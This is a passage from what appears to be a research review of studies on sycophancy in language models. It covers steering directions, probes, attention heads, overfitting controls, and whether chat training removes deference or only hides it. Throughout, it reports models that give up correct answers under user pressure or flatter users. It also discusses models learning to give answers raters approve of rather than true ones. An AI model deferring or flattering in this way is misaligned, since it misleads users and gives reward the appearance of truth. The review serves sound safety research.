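Results from Gemma 3 alone could suggest that deference on facts and deference on opinions share one component, while results from Llama 3.1 alone could suggest that they have separate ones. A description of a "sycophancy direction" is therefore incomplete unless it names the model, the form of deference, and the layer and tokens the direction came from. A vector that works well on the prompts used to produce it can still miss most of the deference that a user would encounter.

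The apparent motive for agreeing may matter as well. When Jain and colleagues added directions to neutral runs of Gemma 2, they recovered 98% of the flattering persona's effect but only 40% of the conflict-avoiding persona's. The model's ordinary activations were closest to the conflict-avoiding persona 85% of the time. If that resemblance is meaningful, vectors built from flattering replies may be a poor fit for the model's everyday deference.

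Different directions could still have a common source. Early in the network, a model might detect that somebody is present or has endorsed an answer, and separate routes might then turn this signal into agreement about facts, opinions or conduct. This would explain why the addressing features have broad effects even though Baez and colleagues found separate vectors in the same Llama model. Blocking the shared signal might affect every form of deference, but it could also make the model ignore reliable sources and useful corrections. Blocking one route would do less damage but leave the other forms in place.

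So far, the components that affect the most forms of deference also seem to be the least specific to deference. To test directly for a removable layer, researchers could build the component from four of the five forms, remove it, and measure how much the fifth form and genuine agreement change.

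## Whether the reported directions survive stricter tests

A vector can also fail on new cases because it reflects chance features of the examples used to compute it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for this problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They found a direction that seemed to predict when a model would give up a correct answer, but it did little better than chance on questions not used to compute it.

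### How random labels produce a direction

Aamir and Bin Adil asked each model trivia questions and then objected to its answers in one of four fixed ways. They doubted the answer ("Are you sure?"), claimed to be an expert, said that the answer was upsetting, or said that everyone else disagreed. They saved the activation at the last token before the model's second answer. Their direction was the difference between the mean activation in dialogues where the model switched to a wrong answer and the mean in dialogues where it kept the right one.

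A pilot with Qwen used 26 dialogues of each kind, from 13 questions, and each activation had 1,536 dimensions. The direction separated these dialogues with an AUROC of 0.81, which looks fairly good, but it scored 0.7 to 0.8 at every layer, and a real signal would probably be stronger at some layers than at others.

A difference of means can separate the examples it was computed from even if their labels are random. Suppose each group has $m$ examples. An example $h_i$ in the first group contributes $h_i/m$ to the direction $w$, so its score, $h_i \cdot w$, includes the positive term $\|h_i\|^2/m$. For an example in the second group, the same term is negative, so the two groups separate.

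This effect grows with the number of dimensions $d$ and shrinks as the groups get larger. If the activations are pure noise, equally strong in every dimension, the expected score on the examples that produced the direction is roughly

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. New examples contributed nothing to $w$, so for them the expected AUROC is 0.5.

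With 1,536 dimensions and 26 examples per group, the formula gives an almost perfect score for meaningless labels. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the effective $d$ is smaller. At the layer the researchers selected, the pilot score was 0.79, which is what the formula gives for noise with about 17 effective dimensions. With the same effective dimensions, and with the harmonic mean of the two group sizes as $m$, it predicts 0.62 for the full sample of 355 dialogues, the same score Aamir and Bin Adil got. The match is partly luck, since they averaged differences within each question and the formula doesn't, but noise alone could still explain both scores.

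When they instead scored each question with a direction computed from the other questions, the pilot AUROC fell to 0.53.

### The protocol and the final scores

Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions, because the four dialogues about each question are nearly copies of one another and holding out only one would leak most of its content through the other three. They also repeated the whole calculation 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question, to see what scores the method produces from meaningless labels.

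*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that shuffled labels and random directions control for different things. Shuffling the labels tests whether the fitting procedure alone would produce the result. Using a random direction with the same statistics as real activations tests whether any typical direction would have the same effect.

As a positive control, the researchers used the same procedure to look for a direction that certainly exists, the one separating prompts with an objection from prompts without one. They decided in advance that, to pass, the direction had to score at least 0.70 on held-out questions and more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

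| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the dialogues that produced the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Control direction, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model scored close to 0.70. Qwen's score just exceeded the threshold from shuffled labels, but it was the highest from 28 layers. The threshold was meant for a single score, and the highest of 28 can easily exceed it by chance.

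Even Qwen's small signal may have little to do with deference. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the four dialogues about a question were identical up to the user's objection. Within a question, only the wording of the objection could distinguish dialogues where the model gave in from those where it didn't. Based on the published counts, ranking the dialogues by objection type alone would give an AUROC of about 0.57 in Qwen and 0.56 in Llama.

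Prompts with and without an objection differ in length and format, and the control direction appeared in the first layers. So the control's perfect score of 1.000 shows that the code works, but not that the method can detect a weak signal. A property known to be present but hard to read would have made a better control. The researchers estimate that a true effect of about 0.62 to 0.65 would have been well above the shuffled threshold.

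### Errors in grading

Wrong labels can also spoil a direction. The easiest way to grade an answer is to check whether it contains the right string, but this fails when the model mentions the right answer only to reject it and agree with the user. If the right answer is Mars, a string matcher would count "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct because it contains "Mars".

Aamir and Bin Adil had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the model's final answer. This put the measured rate of capitulation (giving up a correct answer) about 18 points higher in Qwen and 24 points higher in Llama than string matching did. String matching would therefore have labeled roughly two in five of Qwen's capitulations, and about half of Llama's, as standing firm. If those errors were unrelated to the activations, they would have shrunk Qwen's difference of means by about a quarter, so bad grading can hide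 a real direction. This is a different problem from overfitting, which produces a false direction.

In the first run, the program that read the judge's verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT", so it reported that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had got every trivia question right. The researchers noticed the error because the result was impossible. They later checked samples of unclear verdicts by hand, but they didn't compare the judge with a full set of human labels. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a warning that such limited checking is typical of the field, and evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

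The choice of grader and questions can affect measured accuracy about as much as steering does. When Genadi and colleagues used other questions and replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-235B as the grader, the unsteered Llama model's first answers were apparently 11 points less accurate. That difference is nearly as large as the gain in second-answer accuracy that they attribute to steering.

### Different models yield to different pressure

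The two models in Aamir and Bin Adil's study switched to a wrong answer about equally often overall, in 41.8% of dialogues for Qwen and 43.1% for Llama. But they yielded to different objections:

| The user's objection | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Everyone else disagrees | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| The user is an expert | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| The answer is upsetting | 37.7% | 52.4% |

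Qwen gave in to bare doubt but not to the emotional appeal on 32 questions and did the opposite on 13. For Llama, the numbers were 8 and 32. Both differences remained significant after correction for testing several pairs of objections.

Part of the contrast depends on what counts as giving in. Llama sometimes withdrew its answer without offering another, most often after "Are you sure?" (24 of 164 dialogues). The table leaves out these cases. If they counted as giving in, Llama would have given in to the emotional appeal in 12 more dialogues than to bare doubt, instead of 24 more. Qwen rarely withdrew an answer without replacing it, so its results would hardly change.

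One pattern in the pilot also disappeared with more data. All five of Qwen's withdrawn answers in the pilot came after the user said that everyone else disagreed (exact test, p < 0.001). That objection ended with "Could you double-check?", which might have prompted the model to say that it couldn't. In the larger dataset, the withdrawals were spread across three of the four objections.

These differences make it harder to find a general direction. A vector computed from "Are you sure?" dialogues covers the kind of pressure that works best on Qwen but not the kind that works best on Llama. The two models could then get different results because the examples suit one better than the other, even if both represent deference in the same way.

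### What the null result covers

Aamir and Bin Adil examined only the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Genadi and colleagues had already found that steering works poorly there and better at selected attention heads, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. The null result also provides little evidence about the opinion heads, because they matter mainly when the user suggests another answer, and none of the four objections includes one.

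Vennemeyer and colleagues' results depend heavily on token position. In Llama 3.3 70B, their arithmetic directions had an AUROC of 0.97 at the last token of the response, 0.96 one token earlier, and 0.68 two tokens earlier. Between the last token and two tokens earlier, the AUROC for general claims fell from 1.00 to 0.56, and the cosine between the arithmetic and general-claims directions fell from 0.68 to −0.12.

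They take this as a reason to read activations at the end, where the signal is strongest. But by then the model has just written a false answer, and the signal may reflect that answer. If so, their high scores are compatible with the null result, because activations could carry a lot of information about what the model has written after deferring even if they barely predict whether it will defer.

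Buchan used activations from before the reply to predict whether Llama 3 8B would agree with a claim. This worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 on held-out topics at layer 8. But the test included cases such as rejecting a flat Earth and affirming a round one, so it partly tested whether the activations reflect the truth of the claim. A good score therefore doesn't require a representation of deference.

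Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may also lack a direction that larger models have. Pandey's probe for whether a user is wrong transferred poorly to isolated statements in a Qwen2.5 model of this size. It transferred well in Gemma-2-2B, which is only slightly larger, so size may not explain the poor transfer in Qwen2.5.

The word "usable" in the title goes further than the evidence. Aamir and Bin Adil planned to test the direction's causal effect only if it passed their reading test, so they never steered either model. Requiring a pass first assumes that a direction must be readable to be useful for steering, but steering has worked in other tasks where a reading method failed. The pass mark of 0.70 is also a judgement, and no steering result supports that value.

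Overfitting probably doesn't explain the main positive results. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed directions from thousands of examples, evaluated steering on held-out data, and plotted their AUROCs against a random-label baseline. Genadi and colleagues measured their probes' accuracy on separate validation data. Aamir and Bin Adil write that they know of no earlier study that reports the overfitting control they recommend, but this seems too harsh on Vennemeyer and colleagues.

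Testing on held-out questions only detects directions that fit chance features of the original sample. If a model apologises whenever it gives in, it will also apologise on held-out questions, so a direction for apologies will pass the test. A direction that represents falsehood or the word "Agree" will pass for the same reason. More data won't solve these problems, which require a better contrast between the two sets of examples.

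### Steering varies from one input to the next

Averages can also hide cases where steering fails. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of contrastive activation addition on each question separately. They tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, including the sycophancy set that Panickssery and colleagues had used. They varied the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how fast the score of the wanted option rose relative to that of the other option.

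In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions, which is about what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour. Reporting only the average effect can hide this. If steering raises the relative score by 3 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is +1.4, which would make the steering look successful.

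Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced A against B, and "Yes" against "No", when they built the vectors, but some datasets were still much easier to steer when the wanted answer was, for example, B. Balancing keeps the letter out of the average, but it doesn't make a model equally responsive to both letters.

Vectors also tended to carry over less well to a new prompt that had already changed the model's behaviour. This is awkward for reducing sycophancy, because the aim is to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

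Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) later found much the same in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They tested 36 of these datasets on Llama 2 7B, and steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. Steering worked better on datasets where the differences between paired activations all pointed in a similar direction.

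Braun and colleagues also used seven prompt styles to build steering vectors from the same questions. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well on average. So a vector that changes sycophancy isn't necessarily the direction the model uses, since a very different vector might have worked as well.

Braun and colleagues also found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with cosines above 0.99. The Qwen pilot had 26 dialogues in each group, which is in the unstable range. The comparison is loose, because Braun and colleagues supplied the answers themselves, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil needed the model to produce the sycophantic answers.

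These results come from two older models and multiple-choice questions, but *Steering off Course* also found large differences between models when it tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues tested sycophancy in free text with 20 prompts. Subtracting the vector from Tülu 3 lowered sycophancy on six prompts, raised it on three and left eleven unchanged. In OLMo 3, it lowered sycophancy on twelve and raised it on none.

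The choice of layer can also make a direction look better or worse than it is. Yang and colleagues used the same 300 held-out questions to choose the layer and to measure the effect on multiple-choice answers, so those figures probably overstate the effect a little. For free text in OLMo 3, their selection rule seems to have made the direction look weaker than it is. Adding the vector at the chosen layer did almost nothing, but adding it at layer 15, which the rule had excluded, raised sycophancy more.

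### One checklist for the main studies

Each test in the table below can help rule out a different explanation for the reported effect. Held-out questions check for overfitting, and random directions check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Testing with users who are right shows whether steering makes the model disagree more in general. A general-ability test shows whether steering causes damage unrelated to agreement.

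None of these studies ran all four tests. Vennemeyer et al. and Buchan measured how steering affects agreement with users who are right, but neither tested general ability. In earlier work on Llama 2, Panickssery et al. used MMLU to check general ability but included no users who state a correct answer.

| Study | Held-out questions | Random-direction control | Users who are right | General ability | Model size |
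|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Yes | Random labels for reading, none for steering | Yes | No | 4B–30B steered, up to 70B read |
| Genadi and colleagues | Yes, plus two other question sets | Yes | No separate test | Accuracy of first answers only | 3B and 4B |
| Sixing Chen and colleagues | Not for choosing heads | Label-swapped prompts instead | No | Accuracy without an opinion only | 7B–9B |
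| *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* | Yes, split by topic | Yes, on some items | Yes | No | 8B |
| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | Yes, separate questions for each task | Random heads of matched size | Used to find the heads | True-or-false accuracy only | 1.5B–72B |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, but also used to choose the layer | None in the main steering test | No, opinions only | Coherence of replies only | 3B–8B |
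| Aamir and Bin Adil | Yes, whole questions | Shuffled labels, no steering | Only without steering | No steering to test | 1B and 1.5B |

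## Whether training removes deference or only hides it

The interventions described so far act on a finished model, and their effect ends when the researcher switches them off. Training changes the model's weights, so it could remove deference permanently. It could also leave the tendency in place and only make the model less likely to show it. An unfamiliar prompt or a little more training might then bring it back. The answer depends partly on when deference appears. If the last stage of training adds it, developers may only need to change that stage.

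### Deference in base models

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B already has the opinion heads, at a bit less than half their strength in the chat version. But Sixing Chen and colleagues based that comparison on the ten strongest heads in the chat version, which exaggerates the difference. When they fitted a line to predict each early head's effect in the chat version from its effect in the base version, the slope was 1.33, where 1 would mean no change. Noise in the base measurements flattens the slope, so the effects are probably between 1.33 and 2 times as strong in the chat version.

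Pandey also tested an untuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Seven of its top 15 heads for judging a user's claim were also among its top 15 for judging isolated statements, 10.5 times as many as expected by chance. Pandey concludes that chat training strengthens this structure rather than creating it. The evidence for strengthening is weak, because the overlap in the chat version is slightly lower relative to chance, at 10.2 times (11 of the top 19). The result is also weak evidence about deference, because these heads respond to whether a claim is true, and a base model could have them without ever deferring to anyone.

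Persona directions, including one for sycophancy, seem to appear early in pretraining. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced several of them through the pretraining of two open models, and the early directions still steered the finished chat models.

Base models might contain these components without acting on them. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, therefore measured behaviour in 13 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They gave each one multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Let $g_0$ be the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer when the prompt contains no suggestion, and let $g_s$ be the same difference when it does. Then

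$$\text{push} = g_0 - g_s,$$

and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as $g_0$.

Chat training multiplied the models' typical lead for their top answer over the runner-up by between two and twenty, while accuracy on most of the question sets moved by only a few points. A larger lead can reduce measured sycophancy even if the tendency to defer grows. For example, if a base model has a lead of 1 and the user's opinion pushes against it by 1.5, the model switches answers. If chat training raises the lead to 6 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer even though the opinion's effect has doubled.

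Every base model shifted towards a claim in the prompt. The researchers compared ten pairs of sentences, such as a professor's claim and one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. They did this for five pairings of a base model with its released chat version, on four sets of questions. The base and chat versions ranked the two sentences the same way in 196 of 200 cases.

But much of the shift toward an endorsed answer may not be deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds beyond the effect of mentioning the option. Chat training raised this added effect to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and left it roughly unchanged in the models built on Llama 3.1.

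The Llama result seems to conflict with the stronger opinion heads in the same model, but the two may be compatible because they come from different measures. Sixing Chen and colleagues measured the share of the change in the answer that each head accounts for, and a head's share can double while the total change stays the same. Chat training may have concentrated deference in fewer heads without increasing it.

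### What each stage of chat training adds

Chat training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference training follows, using pairs of better and worse replies. One method is RLHF. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips RLHF's reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs.

The tendency to give in to a bare objection seems to come with chat training. Yao and colleagues waited until a model had answered correctly, then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test gave up at most 20% of their answers at nearly every level of firmness with which the answers were held. Every chat-trained version gave in more often than its base. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. Supervised fine-tuning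 alone was enough to produce this tendency. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

Other evidence conflicts with this. Yao and colleagues note that Genadi and colleagues found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a challenge that gave no reasons. A base model may also keep its answer only because it doesn't treat the objection as a reply to what it said.

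When the user named a different answer, the chat-trained models changed their answers on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, and most of the models gave up firm answers nearly as readily as less firm ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence should give up a firm answer less easily. They attribute it to chat training. However, the base version of Llama 3.1 also changed its answer about half the time at every level of firmness, so chat training can't be the only source.

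Yang and colleagues used three tests to track sycophancy in three open models during their training. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when challenged. The opinion test uses questions from Perez and colleagues, and ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy. All scores are percentages.

| Test and model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
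|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
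| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which in principle doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

Differences in the objections may explain why base models score high on SycEval when the Llama 3.1 base, which Tülu 3 also starts from, rarely gave in to Yao and colleagues' bare objection. SycEval's objections propose another answer, and later ones add authority, arguments and citations. Base Llama also gave way about half the time when Yao and colleagues had the user name an alternative. This base model therefore seems to defer much more to a user who proposes an answer than to one who only expresses doubt, which fits with the evidence that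 a named answer and a bare "Are you sure?" act through different heads.

Human approval could still be an indirect source of the deference that supervised fine-tuning adds. Frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the example replies. An open model that imitates them could pick up deference that human ratings had encouraged in those models.

Yang and colleagues also measured how far the training examples lie along each model's sycophancy direction. Supervised fine-tuning and preference data had similar averages in two of the three families, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all used for supervised fine-tuning. They tended to describe named people and use words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track warmth. In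 all three families, the replies that preference training favours also scored higher on average than the ones it rejects, so preference training pushes towards this direction even where measured sycophancy doesn't rise.

Fixing preference training has limited value if much of the deference is there before it starts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive a version of RLHF that keeps the model as close as possible to what standard RLHF would produce without letting sycophancy rise above the base model's level. That would be a weak guarantee for a model like OLMo 3, whose base version abandoned correct answers 78.4% of the time on SycEval.

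### Lower sycophancy with the error signal intact

Later training can make a model less sycophantic. Pandey compared two releases of Llama 70B that share base weights but differ in their later training. Pandey also used DPO with 1,000 pairs of replies to train two small models against sycophancy. The user was wrong in half the pairs and right in the rest, so that the models wouldn't learn to disagree with everyone.

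| Comparison | Sycophancy | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B | 39% → 3.5% | Top heads shared with the true-or-false task: 57 → 51 of 72 |
| Mistral 7B, before and after DPO | 28% → 2% | Probe AUROC: 0.844 → 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B, before and after DPO | 52% → 28% | Probe AUROC: 0.674 → 0.648 |

The probe learns to detect that a user is wrong and is then tested on telling false statements from true ones. As a control, Pandey ran DPO with the better and worse replies randomly swapped, and the probe scores changed by at most 0.002. The behavioural results come from 50 held-out questions with the same wording as the training prompts, so they don't show whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of pressure.

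Pandey concludes that training "masks" the shared circuit without removing it. That may be true of the circuit, but it doesn't mean that training masks deference. The heads and the probe carry information about whether a claim is false, which a model needs in order to correct the user, so even a model with no tendency to defer should still have it.

Zephyr 7B, which another team made from Mistral 7B with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks barely changed (0.846 to 0.848). This correlation can't be a measure of deference, because it stays about the same whether sycophancy falls tenfold or more than triples.

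The results from removing the direction are more informative. Removing Pandey's "sycophancy direction", which seems to carry the signal that the user is wrong, raised agreement with wrong claims by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3. To see what the larger effect could mean, suppose again that the score for agreeing is the pull of the user's opinion minus the error signal:

| | Pull of the opinion | Error signal | Score | Score without the error signal |
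|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Training weakens the pull | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Training strengthens the signal | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

Both kinds of training lower the score to −1. If training only strengthened the error signal, the pull toward deference would remain at full strength, and removing the signal would give the trained model the same score as the old model without its signal. If training only weakened the pull toward deference, removing the signal would change the score by as much as it did before training.

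Llama 3.3 shows signs of both cases. With the direction removed, it agreed with about 30.5% of wrong claims, compared with about 49.5% for Llama 3.1. This was also below Llama 3.1's 39% with the direction intact. But removing the direction had a larger effect on Llama 3.3, about 2.5 in log-odds compared with about 0.4 for Llama 3.1. The simplest reading is that the newer training both weakened the pull of the opinion and made the answer depend more on the error signal. How much each change contributed is uncertain, because this is only one pair of models and projecting out a direction may remove more than the error signal.

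Before DPO, removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral slightly widened the gap between the model's responses to true and false statements, but after DPO, removing it narrowed the gap by 18%. Pandey takes this as a sign that the two tasks had become more closely linked. If so, training changed the mechanism rather than only hiding it.

A study could show that deference survives training only by measuring something that carries the user's opinion. For example, it could silence the opinion heads before and after training against sycophancy, or compare how strongly a user's claim pushes the model at both points. Nobody seems to have done this for a model whose sycophancy fell sharply, as Llama 3.3's did.

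### Training against an internal component

Developers can also use an internal component during training. Two of the three main methods date from 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest because their models are long out of date.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put a linear probe inside the reward model. The probe gives each reply $t$ a sycophancy score $S(t)$, which they subtract from the ordinary reward $R(t)$:

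$$\hat R(t) = R(t) - \lambda S(t).$$

They chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward. They noticed that a probe trained only on opinion questions would penalise every agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. To prevent this, they added questions with known answers and labelled a reply sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant were wrong.

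A chat model wrote up to 32 comments on a poem that the user claimed to like or dislike, and the one with the highest reward was selected. With the original reward from UltraRM, a public reward model, choosing from more comments made the selected comment more sycophantic, but adding the penalty reversed this effect. With a smaller reward model, choosing from more comments reduced sycophancy even under the original reward, and the penalty reduced it further.

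Papadatos and Freedman didn't measure how their method affected general ability. They also used the new reward only to filter the chat model's replies, not to train the model, so any tendency to flatter stayed in its weights. Full reinforcement learning would change the weights, but it might also teach the model to write sycophantic replies that the probe fails to detect.

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Wei Chen and colleagues trained only the attention heads that most affected whether a model apologised when told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The training examples showed an assistant keeping correct answers and revising wrong ones. The table gives the results for Llama-2-13B, including two tests of general ability, StrategyQA for reasoning and GSM8K for school mathematics. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, here across the whole network.

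| What they trained | Correct answers kept after doubt | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9% | 64.2% | 33.9% |
| All weights | 84.1% | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| 64 selected heads | 86.7% | 65.3% | 35.5% |
| LoRA | 79.7% | 66.0% | 37.9% |
| 64 random heads | 74.1% | not reported | not reported |

Training all the weights lowered the GSM8K score by 8.6 points, while training the selected heads did not lower the score on either of these tests and reduced it by 2.4 points on a programming test. The difference was larger in Mistral 7B, where full training cut StrategyQA accuracy from 65.8% to 8.2% and training the selected heads left it at 66.7%.

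It is less clear how much choosing the right heads matters. Random heads gave about four-fifths of the improvement, and LoRA preserved general ability just as well without a search for heads. Much of the benefit may come simply from changing less of the model.

This study has some direct evidence that training weakened the components behind the behaviour. When the researchers repeated their search after training, the five most influential heads had all lost influence, and the effect of one had fallen from 3.77% to 0.64%. Training largely removed one form of deference, but on the opinion questions by Perez and colleagues, which test another form, the trained model still sided with the user 81.3% of the time, down from 83.5%.

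The most recent of the three methods, described in *Persona Vectors* (2025) by Runjin Chen and colleagues, steers the model during fine-tuning. It adds a vector for a trait such as sycophancy to the activations while the model trains on data that would otherwise make it more sycophantic. Because the vector already supplies the sycophancy in the data, the weights need to change less to fit it. Developers then leave the vector out when people use the model. In two small chat models, this limited the rise in sycophancy and preserved MMLU accuracy better than subtracting the vector from the finished model did. The method guards against sycophancy that new data would add, but there is no reason to expect it to remove sycophancy the model had already learned.

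### Sycophancy in current frontier models

Developers of frontier models mostly publish behavioural results. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, though it ranks Sonnet 5's overall alignment below that of Anthropic's more capable recent models. Training that only made a model more discouraging would also lower its sycophancy score, so a fair test has to include ideas that deserve praise.

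Sycophancy in real conversations can vary widely by topic. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

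Training may have reduced deference mainly where answers are easy to check, and left more of it in matters of belief and personal life. But people may also push harder on these subjects, and classifiers may be worse at distinguishing tact from flattery. Comparing how much the same user's views affect the model across subjects, when stated equally firmly, would help separate these explanations.

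## Whether removing deference would leave a truthful model

If developers could remove every form of deference from a model without otherwise harming it, its answers would no longer depend on what the user believed, but they could still be wrong wherever the people who rated its training answers were wrong.

### Two arguments about what would remain

The hopeful view treats deference as a removable layer:

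1. Deference is separable. Some component makes the answer depend on the user's opinion, and removing it changes little else.
2. Knowledge survives the removal. The model then answers as it would if nobody had stated an opinion.
3. When nobody has stated an opinion, the model reports what it internally represents as true.
4. So a model without deference reports what it knows.

The experiments on directions and attention heads mostly test the first two premises. The third is easy to overlook because it seems obviously true of questions like 18 − 12, but it amounts to assuming the point in dispute, that the model would be a direct translator once deference was removed.

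The opposing view starts from how training works:

1. Approval training rewards the answers that raters judge to be good, whether or not the prompt contains an opinion.
2. Raters bring their own beliefs to every question, including their mistaken ones.
3. Where those beliefs are wrong, a model can earn more reward by giving the answer a typical rater believes than by giving the true one.
4. A user's stated opinion is one more clue to what the reader will approve of, and deference is the model's response to that clue.
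5. So removing deference makes the model ignore the clue, but it still answers as a typical rater would.

This only requires the model to have learned which answers people approve of, not to represent a person explicitly. The view is compatible with a cleanly separable deference component, so finding one wouldn't count against it. Failing to find one wouldn't establish the view either, because a model that treats the user's claim as evidence would also mix deference with its own knowledge.

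Shapira and colleagues' analysis of RLHF supports the third step. Their theorem applies to any behaviour that a reward can favour, not only to agreement with a user. The same formula holds if $p$ is the base model's chance of repeating a popular misconception that the user hasn't mentioned, so training can amplify such errors too. Shapira and colleagues exclude these errors from their definition of sycophancy and call them competency failures. That is reasonable in a study of sycophancy, but it groups errors that raters have rewarded with plain ignorance. Their proposed correction penalises agreement with a user's false belief, so it wouldn't affect errors on questions where the user has expressed no view.

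### Two models that differ in one answer

A truth-based model and a rater-based model could have the same shift towards the user, strong enough that each gives the user's answer whenever the user states one. When the user doesn't state an answer, the truth-based model gives the true answer and the rater-based model gives the answer a typical rater believes.

Raters can easily check 7 × 8. They may do worse on a well-known puzzle that asks what a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Suppose the typical rater believes the ball costs 10 cents, and a user gets both questions wrong.

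| | 7 × 8 | Price of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| User's claim | 54 | 20 cents |
| Truth-based model with the shift | 54 | 20 cents |
| Rater-based model with the shift | 54 | 20 cents |
| Truth-based model without the shift | 56 | 5 cents |
| Rater-based model without the shift | 56 | 10 cents |

The two models differ only in their answers about the price of the ball, and only after the shift is removed. The removal worked perfectly in both, so no measure of its success could distinguish them.

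Removing deference can make the rater-based model less accurate. If the user correctly says 5 cents, the model agrees while it defers but answers 10 cents once deference is removed. If the user says 10 cents, the model gives that answer both before and after, so the removal seems to have failed. Something like this may have happened when Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B on TruthfulQA and it still endorsed most of the misinformation.

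But a model that had learned the misinformation as fact from its pretraining text would behave the same way. A wrong answer about the ball therefore isn't enough to identify rater modelling. We would also need evidence that the model can find the correct answer, for example by solving the same pair of equations without the story.

### What the steering experiments leave out

Many of the studies keep only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has stated an opinion. In the example, this filter would discard the ball question for the rater-based model, which gets it wrong even without a stated opinion. The two models agree on the remaining questions.

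In their TruthfulQA test, Genadi and colleagues treated the 36% of questions that Gemma got wrong both before and after an objection as out of scope. Some of these could matter here, because the dataset collects common misconceptions. Steering the attention heads barely changed the accuracy of answers given before any objection, and nearly half of them were still wrong. The models have only 3 and 4 billion parameters, so many of these errors may come from a lack of knowledge, but nobody has determined which ones the models could have avoided.

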